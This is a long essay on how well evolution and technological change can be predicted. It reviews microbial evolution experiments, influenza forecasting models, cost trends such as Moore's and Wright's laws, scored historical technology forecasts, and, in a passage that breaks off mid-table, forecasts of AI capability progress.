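Biologists can start many identical populations of microbes and see whether they evolve alike. In one experiment that Orgogozo describes, 115 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, previously adapted to 37°C, spent 2,000 generations at 42.2°C. All became better than their ancestor at surviving and reproducing in the heat. Sequencing one bacterium from each population revealed more than 1,000 mutations, but most seemed to affect one of two systems, both involved in copying genes into RNA.

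In another experiment, eight populations of yeast grew with very little sulfate. After about 200 generations, the researchers sequenced two clones from each population. Fifteen of the 16 clones had extra copies of *SUL1*, a gene for a protein that carries sulfate into the cell, and the other clone had changes within the gene. But the number of copies ranged from two to 16, and the duplicated stretch of DNA had different ends in every clone. A forecaster could therefore have learned to predict which gene would change, but not the exact mutation.

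In fruit flies, as in Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata, the coarser description can be easier to predict than the details. Crocker, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Interdisciplinary approaches to predicting evolutionary biology*, summarise a review which found that fruit fly traits under selection respond very predictably, while the frequencies of the gene variants behind them are much less predictable.

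The longest of these experiments began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. They live on a small supply of glucose and had passed 70,000 generations when *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* was published. Much of their evolution was parallel. All twelve evolved to grow faster than their ancestor, and Orgogozo lists two genes, *pykF* and *nadR*, that mutated repeatedly in separate populations.

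The glucose solution also contains plenty of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and none of the twelve populations did for more than 30,000 generations. After 15 years, one population evolved the ability. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was still the only one after 30 years.

This single success has two possible explanations. Citrate use might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or it might need earlier mutations that this population happened to have. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by thawing samples frozen throughout the population's history and letting them evolve again. If the mutation were just rare, old and recent samples should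 have been about equally likely to evolve citrate use. The recent samples were more likely to, so something in the population's history had raised the chance. Even the recent samples evolved it only rarely, so a forecaster who knew about the raised chance still could not have said when it would happen.

Conway Morris accepts this result but calls the contingency "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and so can wild *E. coli* that carry the right plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. He is right if the question is whether some bacterium will ever feed on citrate. But Lenski's flasks contained no other bacteria to supply a plasmid, and an observer in 1988 would have wanted to know which population would change and when.

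The citrate users became dominant and diversified. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) reports that bacteria that could not use citrate survived beside them for more than 10,000 generations, living on glucose and on molecules that the citrate users released, and then died out. A forecaster who failed to predict citrate use would also have missed these later events.

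### Which mutational paths selection can follow

An experiment like Lenski's records only the paths that populations happened to take. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, examined every path between two versions of a beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria by breaking down antibiotics such as penicillin. Five mutations together make the enzyme tens of thousands of times more effective against the antibiotic cefotaxime. These mutations can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders.

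Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of the five mutations, put each into *E. coli* and measured how much cefotaxime the bacteria could withstand. They counted a path as open to natural selection only if every step increased resistance. Only 18 of the 120 possible paths met this condition. The table shows one of the most likely.

| Mutation added | Resistance (micrograms of cefotaxime per millilitre) |
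|---|---|
| None | 0.088 |
| G238S | 1.4 |
| E104K | 360 |
| A42G | 2,100 |
| M182T | 2,900 |
| g4205a | 4,100 |

The other 102 orders fail because four of the five mutations help only in some combinations. M182T alone gives no benefit, and measured resistance with it was 0.063, slightly lower than without it. But adding it to G238S raises resistance from 1.4 to 32. G238S makes the enzyme better at destroying the drug but less stable, and M182T restores the stability. Selection therefore favors M182T only when G238S or another suitable mutation is already present. Biologists call this dependence between mutations epistasis.

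Some of the 18 open paths are more likely than others. If every helpful mutation has the same chance of spreading, four paths account for half the total probability. If mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, which is a more realistic assumption, just two paths account for half. Weinreich and colleagues therefore suggest that protein evolution might be surprisingly repetitive if it were replayed.

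However, their calculation gives only the likely order of five mutations that researchers had already identified, and could not have identified those five in advance. It also assumes that each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises, that bacteria don't exchange genes, and that cefotaxime is the only drug they face, whereas bacteria in hospitals encounter many antibiotics.

Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution*, cite the same experiment as a reason why evolution is hard to predict, because early mutations affect which later ones selection will favour. The two readings are compatible. Epistasis rules out most paths, which makes forecasting easier, but it also makes the rest of the path depend on a first step that may be due to chance. In this enzyme, chance could affect only the route. Every combination except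 the best could be improved by a single mutation, so selection would always lead to the best one. If several combinations had been impossible to improve with a single mutation, the first step might have determined which of them the population reached.

Occasionally, a population has hardly any genetic ways to adapt, which makes its evolution easier to predict. *Towards evolutionary predictions* (Wortel, Agashe and colleagues, 2022) describes 20 patients with HIV who took a single drug, 3TC. In 19 of them, the virus became resistant within three months through the same mutation. A doctor could have forecast the resistance, the mutation and roughly when it would appear. Wortel and colleagues call this case exceptional. More often, prediction is harder because helpful mutations are so rare that their timing is unpredictable, because there are too many of them, or because the environment changes.

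### Missing data and real randomness

A forecast of evolution can fail because the forecaster lacks information or because the outcome is partly random. Nosil and colleagues call these data limits and random limits. Random limits come from mutation and from genetic drift, the chance changes in how common each gene variant is in a finite population. Data limits arise when natural selection is driving a population in a definite direction but biologists don't know enough about the selection, the environment or how the trait is inherited. In the formula for the expected Brier score, missing data adds to the forecaster's error, (*p* − *q*)², while randomness adds to the part that nobody can remove, *q*(1 − *q*).

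Limited data can make evolution hard to predict, as a finch population on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major shows. Droughts there change the mix of large and small seeds, and that mix determines which beaks are best for the finch, *Geospiza fortis*. Biologists understand this selection well, but past beak sizes account for only about 14% of the variation in later ones because nobody can predict when the next drought will come.

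The stick insect *Timema cristinae* has striped and unstriped forms, and their past frequencies account for about 90% of the variation in their later frequencies. This is probably because birds concentrate on whichever form is common, so the rare form survives better until it becomes common and the birds switch to it. In an experiment, striped insects did much better than unstriped ones when they started as 20% of the population, but results varied from trial to trial when they started as 80%. The selection is therefore not fully understood, even in this case.

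Nosil and colleagues are optimistic that more data will improve forecasts like these, but this may be only partly true for the finches. Better records of seeds and rainfall might help within a season, but chaos would still limit forecasts of a particular drought many years ahead. Nosil and colleagues classify chaos as a data limit because it is not truly random, but in practice it may be as hard to overcome as true randomness.

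### How a flu forecast works

Influenza gives biologists a chance to test their forecasts every year. Many of them use a model that Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig introduced in 2014. It multiplies each strain's present share of the virus population by a growth factor, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{x_i(t)\,e^{f_i}}{\sum_j x_j(t)\,e^{f_j}}.$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of strain *i*, *f*ᵢ is its fitness, and one step of *t* is a year. Suppose a strain has 10% of the population and multiplies three times as much over the year as the rest. Its new share is (0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 25%. If it kept the same advantage, it would reach 50% after two years and 75% after three.

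The hard part is estimating the fitness values before the strains have grown. Łuksza and Lässig's original model used only genetic sequences. It raised a strain's estimated fitness for mutations at the sites where antibodies attach, since these may help the strain escape immunity, and lowered it for mutations elsewhere in haemagglutinin, since most of these do some harm.

*Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues, 2024) adds laboratory tests and records of infections. Influenza viruses make red blood cells clump together, and antibodies can prevent this. Researchers infect a ferret with one strain, take its blood serum and repeatedly dilute it by half until it no longer stops another strain from causing clumps. If only concentrated serum works, the second strain has partly escaped immunity to the first. The dataset used in the paper contains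 nearly 30,000 such measurements from 2010 to 2023.

A strain gains from escaping immunity only if many people have that immunity. Meijers and colleagues therefore combine each clade's share in a region with the number of flu cases reported there to estimate which strains people have recently caught. They use about 370,000 reported cases and 40,000 virus sequences a year. They then calibrate the model against how fast each clade's share has been rising or falling.

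These forecasts are useful for up to about a year, according to Wortel and colleagues. One reason is that errors in the growth factor compound. If a forecaster knows only that the strain at 10% multiplies between two and five times as much as the rest each year, its share will be between 18% and 36% after one year and between 31% and 74% after two. The growth factor also changes, because a strain leaves more people immune to it as it spreads. And the formula can only redistribute shares among existing strains, because a strain that has not yet arisen has a share of zero, which stays zero whatever the growth factor.

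*Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution* measured how much forecasting models improve on assuming no change. The researchers forecast the H3N2 population a year ahead, matched the predicted haemagglutinins to the real ones as closely as possible, and scored each forecast by the average number of amino acids that differed. They tuned the models on data up to October 2015, then tested them on the next four years.

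| Basis of the forecast | Error up to 2015 (amino acids) | Error 2015–2019 (amino acids) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.40 | 6.82 |
| Recent growth and harmful mutations | 5.44 | 7.70 |
| Ferret antibody tests and harmful mutations | 5.82 | 5.97 |
| Best possible using existing strains | 2.60 | 2.28 |

The model that did best on the earlier data did worse than no forecast on the later data. The model that used antibody tests kept its advantage, but it removed only about a fifth as much error as a perfect choice among existing strains would have. The test covers eight forecasts, so one or two unusual seasons could have changed the ranking. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any model of viral evolution judged only on the years used to build it.

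The same researchers also ran the models on simulated viruses. They knew every simulated strain's true fitness, so they could separate error due to missing data from error with other causes. On the test years of the simulation, a forecast based on true fitness had an error of 7.38 amino acids, compared with 9.07 for a forecast of no change and 4.85 for the best possible forecast. So perfect knowledge of each strain's present fitness would remove only about 40% of the error that the best possible forecast would. The rest probably comes largely from events during the year that better laboratory tests on today's viruses can't reveal, such as new mutations that carry one branch of a clade ahead of the others.

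### What sequence models add

Machine learning offers another way to judge a strain before it spreads. A protein language model is trained to predict hidden amino acids in millions of natural protein sequences. It can then score any sequence, including one that nobody has seen in nature, by how well the sequence fits the patterns of working proteins.

*High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* uses such a model, ESM2, to ask the kind of question Weinreich and colleagues asked, but about two beta-lactamases that differ at 163 positions instead of five. Those changes can be made one at a time in about 10²⁹¹ different orders, far too many to test in a laboratory. When the researchers made the changes in random order, the intermediate proteins scored worse than either original protein. A guided search found ten paths on which the scores stayed between those of the two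 originals.

This suggests that evolution could get from one enzyme to the other without passing through broken proteins, but doesn't show that it would. The scores are a proxy for fitness, which nobody measured, and they only had to stay roughly level along the path, whereas Weinreich and colleagues required an improvement at every step. The researchers also chose which enzyme the path would end at.

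A high score means that a protein would probably work. Forecasting that it will arise and spread also requires knowing whether existing strains are within a few mutations of it, whether it would help a virus outcompete other strains, and when this would happen. The haemagglutinin that dominated ten years ago is a plausible sequence, since viruses carrying it infected millions of people, but many people now have antibodies against it because of those infections. A model that scores only the sequence will give it the same score before and after people became immune.

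One model in the H3N2 study used laboratory measurements of how every possible single amino-acid change affected the haemagglutinin of a 2009 strain, A/Perth/16/2009. These directly measure whether the protein still works, which a language model can only estimate. Yet the model's forecasts had an error of 7.80 amino acids in 2015–2019, worse than assuming no change. A crude count of mutations outside the antibody sites had a smaller error, 6.53. The laboratory measurements had worked best for 2007–08, when the group of viruses that includes the Perth strain was first emerging, which suggests that they were too specific to that strain to apply to its descendants. A language model trained on many strains might avoid this problem, but it would still need information about immunity and competition.

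EVEscape, which researchers at Harvard and Oxford published in 2023, added some of that information. For each possible mutation in a viral protein, it combined estimates of whether the protein would still work, whether antibodies could reach the site and whether the mutation would make them bind less tightly. The researchers trained it on sequences from before the COVID-19 pandemic, and many of the mutations it ranked highly later appeared in the coronavirus. But the ranking didn't estimate when a mutation would spread or what share of infections would carry it, so health officials could use it to decide which mutations to watch for, but not to predict which variant would dominate the next winter.

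VaxSeer, which MIT researchers published in 2025, comes closer to a forecast of that kind. It uses a protein language model to predict how common each haemagglutinin will be in the coming season, and a second model to predict how well antibodies against each candidate vaccine would recognise it. The researchers tested it on past seasons, and its H3N2 choices usually matched the circulating viruses better than those of WHO's experts, who are a demanding baseline. But the researchers measured the match with antibody tests, which can mislead, as they did for subclade K. Picking one strain is also easier than forecasting every clade's share.

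Tests on past seasons can overstate a model's accuracy if the model was built using knowledge of what happened later. Łuksza and Lässig's original model relied on 49 antibody sites, which came from a survey of successful mutations between 1968 and 2005. In the H3N2 study, a model based on those sites beat the no-change forecast at the first three test dates, then failed when predicting 2006. The researchers concluded that its earlier success came partly from "borrowing from the future". A language model can have the same problem on a larger scale if its training data include viruses that appeared after the forecast date. A fair test has to exclude all of those viruses and any design choices that depended on knowing what happened after that date.

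### New ways of living

All these forecasts concern kinds of change biologists already knew about: drug resistance, beak size, or the share of an existing clade. None involved a new body plan. Wortel and colleagues explicitly exclude the evolution of new species from their review of evolutionary predictions.

Mas, Lagadeuc and Vandenkoornhuyse (2020), in *Reflections on the Predictability of Evolution*, suggest that it is easier to forecast which abilities organisms will lose than which they will gain. They imagine an organism that can take up ten nutrients but lives where only one is available. Over many generations, its descendants will probably specialise in that nutrient and lose the unused abilities, because selection no longer preserves the genes for them. It is much harder to predict whether they will evolve the ability to use an eleventh. The paper doesn't test this idea, but it fits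 Lenski's populations, where improvement on glucose was common and citrate use appeared once.

Citrate use is also the closest that these experiments have come to a new ecological role, and other bacteria in the flask had to adjust to it. Biologists could have estimated its probability in 1988, because they had added the citrate and knew that other species could eat it. They could not have done this for a role nobody had thought of, just as someone who had seen only lungs could not have estimated the probability of a swim bladder.

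Biologists may be unable to study the largest evolutionary changes by experiment. Some researchers have tried to recreate steps towards multicellular life, though they know which outcome they are looking for. Orgogozo doubts that anyone could recreate the origin of mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell, because it might take thousands or millions of years. If that event happened only once, biologists also can't estimate its odds by counting cases, as they can with eyes. Humans could not have evolved without mitochondria, so they would find at least one case in their past even if the chance was one in a billion.

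## How far technological change has been predicted

Nobody can restart technology from an earlier stage, the way Lenski's group restarted evolution from frozen bacteria. But companies have recorded the costs of many products for decades, and forecasters have published dated predictions, so anyone can compare both with what happened later.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

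$$p_t = p_0\,e^{\mu t}.$$

Here *p*₀ is the starting cost, *p*ₜ is the cost *t* years later, and *μ* is negative if the cost is falling. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites improvement rates that range from 3.1% to 65% a year across fields but stay roughly steady within each field.

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed a law that depends on how much people have made instead of how long they have been making it. Each doubling of cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, cuts the cost of a unit by a fixed share. If the first unit costs *c*₁, the cost after *x* units is

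$$c(x) = c_1 x^{-w}.$$

If cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, *w* is about 0.32, and after ten doublings the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of what it was. Ten doublings take cumulative output from one unit to 1,024, and the eleventh requires another 1,024 units. A new technology therefore gets cheaper much faster than an old one that factories make at the same rate. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) applies the same formula to other kinds of performance, such as speed of production.

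*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) explains that Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, is equivalent to Moore's law, which relates cost to time, whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. For example, if cumulative production grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years, so a 20% fall in cost per doubling is a fall of about 7% a year.

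The two laws give different forecasts only when growth in output speeds up or slows down. This matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a new battery. Under Wright's law, buying more batteries makes them cheaper, whereas under Moore's law they get cheaper with time, however many are bought. Past costs can't easily show which law is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from the two laws and found that their errors were nearly always in the same direction and of similar size.

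### Testing the trends

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene, beer and milk. For each starting year, they calculated the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the previous five years and assumed it would continue. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

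Their model treats the logarithm of cost, *y*ₜ, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Nothing pulls the cost back to an old trend line. If a shock makes solar panels unusually cheap one year, the next year's change starts from the lower price.

Forecasts from this model go wrong in two ways. First, the shocks add up. Over *t* years they contribute *tK*² to the variance of the error. Second, the forecaster has to estimate the trend from *m* yearly changes, so the estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. She then multiplies that estimate by *t*, which multiplies its variance by *t*². The total is

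$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right).$$

The table applies this to a technology with ten years of data and *K* = 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar modules.

| Horizon (years) | From shocks, *t* | From the estimated trend, *t*²/*m* | Total | Typical miss in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | a factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | a factor of 2.0 |
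| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | a factor of 3.2 |

The typical error in the logarithm is the square root of the variance, so it is √(60/7.5), or about 2.8, times as large at twenty years as at five. In the terms Nosil and colleagues used for evolution, the error in the estimated trend is a data limit and the shocks are a random limit. An endless cost record would remove only the error in the trend, so the typical error at twenty years would still be more than half its present size.

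The squared errors in the real data were about twice what this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. The match is partly a result of choosing the strength of this effect to fit the errors, although a single value might not have fit all twenty horizons. There was also evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

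The choice of technologies probably makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose cost had fallen over their whole record, which nobody could have known at the start. The 13 they dropped include crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They found that randomly removing half of the remaining 53 made little difference, but this doesn't show how well the method works for a technology that stops improving. The flu model had a similar advantage because it relied on antibody sites discovered later.

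Still, the method gives a forecast with a stated uncertainty, which others can score. From data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond predicted that solar modules would keep getting about 10% cheaper a year, with roughly a 5% chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Experts don't always do better than a simple trend. For several decades, they underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

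Extending solar power's past growth suggested that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, but Farmer and Lafond noted that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. A technology's market share must stop growing before it passes 100%, but its cost can keep halving without reaching zero.

### When one technology replaces another

The cost of a calculation kept falling as computing went from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The trend could continue through these changes because it measures how much calculation people get for their money, whatever type of machine they use. Engineers adopt a new device mainly when it does the job better or more cheaply, or when they expect it soon will. Each successful replacement therefore lowers the cost further, while failed replacements never become part of the trend.

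This explains the direction of the trend but not why it is so steady. Over long periods, though, it isn't always steady. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially, so Moore's law may be a good approximation only over spans of about 50 years. The cost of DNA sequencing dropped abruptly after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of fragments at once, and a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been far too high. Of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing had both the fastest improvement and the largest yearly shocks. In general, technologies that improved faster were harder to predict.

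*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright's original law covered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, not the replacement of one design with another. Later researchers extended the law to whole series of designs.

A decline in cost can also level off because one part of the cost has no downward trend. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a long-term trend. Even if engineers eliminated every other cost, the electricity would still cost about 40% as much as before, unless the stations also burned less coal. Solar modules have no comparable fuel cost, and their price fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

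A forecaster can't use any of these trends to predict which device comes next. Someone in 1950 could have projected the falling cost of calculation twenty years ahead without any idea of an integrated circuit. Similarly, a forecaster can't tell from H3N2's steady rate of change which clade will become dominant.

### Checking lists of predictions

Researchers have checked old lists of forecasts to find out whether anyone can predict particular technologies. The best-known list is by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two futurists at the Hudson Institute, who in 1967 published 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 45% received an average rating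 of at least "Okay", which Albright counted as accurate.

The judges gave high marks to "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts to home receivers. They gave some of the lowest to months-long human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright suggests that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers getting steadily better and cheaper, so they could extend that trend.

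Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, draws a different lesson from the same list. He argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than occurred, and would have underestimated progress only in electronics. This is compatible with Albright's result, because a forecast that something will exist by 2000 still comes true if it exists by 1985, so unexpectedly fast progress makes such forecasts look good. Kay also notes that some inventions were technically feasible but failed to spread, such as automated department stores, which shoppers didn't want.

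In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) doubts that anyone can say how good a 45% success rate is. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items, so there is no baseline for comparison. Some forecasts were too vague to judge, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and the judges disagreed widely about how many had come true. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future in their book.

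Their confidence is easier to criticise. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. This could mean only that they thought most of the innovations had a good chance, but Muehlhauser found a clue in a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which implies probabilities between about 17% and 83%. The 100 main forecasts should therefore each have had a probability above 83%. If we give each one 0.9 and 45 came true, the Brier score is

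$$0.45(0.9-1)^2 + 0.55(0.9-0)^2 = 0.45,$$

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.5 every time.

Military forecasts from the 1990s seem to have done better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the predictions, with at least four scoring each one. A technology counted as real if anyone in any country had demonstrated a complete system in tests, offered it for sale or put it into use. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

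That average is probably too high. Some of the forecasts were easy, such as one that a cruise missile would be stealthy, when the US Air Force already had such a missile, the AGM-129, in the early 1990s. Another source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while a third predicted that no ground or air platform would have one, so one of the two had to be right. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti marked down careful forecasters by turning statements like "possible, if research succeeds" into flat predictions. They also published in 2018, two years before the forecasts fell due. The forecasts scored 89% on an even more generous measure, whether they pointed to a promising area of research, but a 1950s forecast of commercial fusion power by 2000 would also pass that test.

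Reported success rates can depend more on how forecasts are scored than on the forecasts themselves. Kott and Perconti report that a 2013 review by Fye and colleagues found only 14% of long-range technology forecasts successful. The review counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would therefore fail if the technology arrived in 2010. Kott and Perconti would count it as correct, because they tested whether the technology existed by the deadline.

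| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | Counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 | 33 years | average rating of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, from the 1990s | 20–30 years | available by 2020, with partial credit | average of 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues | dated technology events | 11 years or more | happened close to the predicted year | 14% |

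Expertise may not make technological forecasts much more accurate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had been fulfilled or were being fulfilled. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field was unrelated to it. People were significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself.

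Famous successes are poor evidence because people remember them for having come true. In 1964 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books, and the press praised his foresight fifty years later. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes an attempt to avoid this bias. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, was commissioned to check predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because all three had thought hard about the future and none was famous merely for being right. It scored only predictions from their nonfiction. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concludes that the three were not great "but weren't terrible either". Readers have since disputed individual verdicts because the predictions were vaguely worded, a problem Muehlhauser also found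 in the 1967 list.

All these studies check the predictions forecasters made, but not the important technologies they failed to predict. A forecaster who made ten obvious predictions could score 100% while missing every technology that mattered. Kott and Perconti consider this omission a more serious limitation than the judges' subjectivity, because failing to foresee a weapon can hurt a country as much as expecting one that never arrives.

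### Combinatorial models of invention

Most inventions combine things that already exist, and some researchers have built models on this fact alone. Suppose a society has *M* technologies and each pair has a small chance *a* each year of producing a new one. There are about *M*²/2 pairs, so

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \frac{aM^2}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M(t) = \frac{M_0}{1 - aM_0t/2}.$$

With ten technologies at the start and *a* = 0.001, the number reaches 20 after 100 years, 40 after 150, 80 after 175, and infinity after 200. Each doubling takes half as long as the last. Kauffman and his colleagues have studied a fuller version, based on the adjacent possible, in which any number of items can combine. In that version, the number of items also stays almost flat for a long time and then shoots up.

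These models predict that growth will accelerate, but they are much less useful for predicting when. In the example, only ten new technologies appear in the first 100 years. Chance could easily have made that seven or thirteen, so an estimate of *a* from the record would have an error of about 30%, and the date of the explosion depends directly on *a*. The prediction of infinitely many technologies also can't be right, because someone has to find, build and test each combination.

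In 2006 W. Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak wrote a program that combined simple logic circuits at random and kept those that met, or came closer to meeting, a need on a list, such as adding two numbers. It eventually produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers, which has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. There are about 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ functions of that size, so random search would never have found the right one. The program found it by first building circuits that met simpler needs. But Arthur and Polak had written the list of needs themselves.

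Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, let the needs change as well. In their model, a society has one string of 0s and 1s for its technology and another for its needs, problems and goals. The effectiveness *E* of the technology is 1 if the strings are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ more. If the technology string has length *C*ₜ and the needs string has length *C*ₛ, the society's resources are

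$$R = C_s E - C_t(1-E).$$

Two strings of 100 digits with *E* = 0.8 produce 80 − 20 = 60 units. At *E* = 0.5 they produce nothing. Longer strings offer larger rewards but also larger losses when they don't match.

Each unit of resources lets the society try one change to one of the strings, by adding, removing or flipping a digit. The society sometimes accepts the change regardless of its effect, and otherwise only if it makes the strings match better. Winters and Charbonneau varied how selective the society was about changes to its technology and to its needs, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination.

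About 98% of runs ended because the society ran out of resources. When a society accepted too many changes at random, its strings diverged and it soon collapsed. When societies were almost perfectly selective, most surviving runs got stuck with strings of about 11 digits. The best survival rate was 11.4%, for societies that were highly selective but still accepted some random changes. In a few runs, growth became open-ended and then accelerated, because larger strings produced more resources, which allowed more attempts.

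The 98% figure depends on which settings Winters and Charbonneau chose to simulate, and they didn't fit the model to historical data, so it isn't an estimate of how often real societies collapse. The simulated societies also never trade, fight or learn from one another. The more useful result is that runs with the same settings could end very differently. Even a forecaster who knew every rule of the model could not tell from the size of a society stuck at 11 digits whether it was about to take off. The strings also contain no information about what a technology does, so even a perfect forecast of their length would not identify an invention.

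### Does technology make the world less predictable?

Technology also changes what there is to predict. Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain’t What It Used to Be*, argue that induction, which means predicting the future from patterns in the past, will become less useful as technology advances. They have two premises:

1. Over time, intelligent beings will be able to affect more of the universe.
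2. The parts of the universe that they can affect are less predictable than the parts they can't.

They conclude that our ability to predict the universe will decline. Their main example is Halley's Comet. In 1945 astronomers could predict its return in 1986 with great confidence because nobody had the means to interfere with it. Astronomers now have better instruments and theories, and they predict that the comet will next come closest to the Sun on 28 July 2061, but by then many countries and companies may be able to knock it off course.

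Climate forecasts are a more practical example. Ćirković and Walker point out that projections for 2100 vary more with assumptions about society, such as how much fuel people burn, than with the choice of physical model. Climate scientists use several scenarios for population, policy and technology, but don't say how likely each one is. Ćirković and Walker think this supports their second premise, since even experts won't forecast what people will do.

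The first premise seems right, but the second is doubtful as a general rule. The argument for it is a comparison between the natural sciences, which predict eclipses, and the social sciences, which can't predict elections decades ahead. These are different things, and a fairer test would compare the same thing with and without human control. People often use control to make things more predictable. The temperature of a room next Tuesday is easier to forecast if the room has a thermostat, and a dam can make a river's flow more regular. A civilisation that could deflect Halley's Comet could also keep it on its predicted path.

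Ćirković and Walker could reply that the forecaster now has to predict whether people will keep the thermostat on. This is the real risk, because control replaces many small natural uncertainties with one large uncertainty about what people will want. Prediction gets easier as long as their goals stay the same, but it may fail completely if those goals change. However, Farmer and Lafond's cost trends also result from intentional human activity, and many are easier to forecast ten years ahead than the weather is. The argument is therefore strongest for exact outcomes that one decision can change and weakest for averages over many decisions.

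### Forecasts of AI progress

AI research is a useful recent case because many forecasts of its progress are precise and have short deadlines. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sponsored a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters' combined prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual result was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until about 2025. Researchers already had formulas for how a language model's average prediction error falls as the model grows, but these didn't predict when a model would start solving such problems.

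Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that AI capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". The contest results only partly support this. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt reported that two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, and that progress was faster than expected on general capabilities but somewhat slower on robustness, the ability to resist inputs designed to fool a system. The forecasters' predictions were also closer to the results than Steinhardt's own.

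Another way to forecast AI is to extend a trend, as with solar panels. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people and estimates the task length at which a given system succeeds half the time. In early 2025 METR reported that this length, called the time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Extending the trend by nine months gives about 150 minutes, but METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was more than twice that, at 320 minutes.

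The forecast depends heavily on how far back the data go. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the same series.

| Data from | Doubling time | Implied growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
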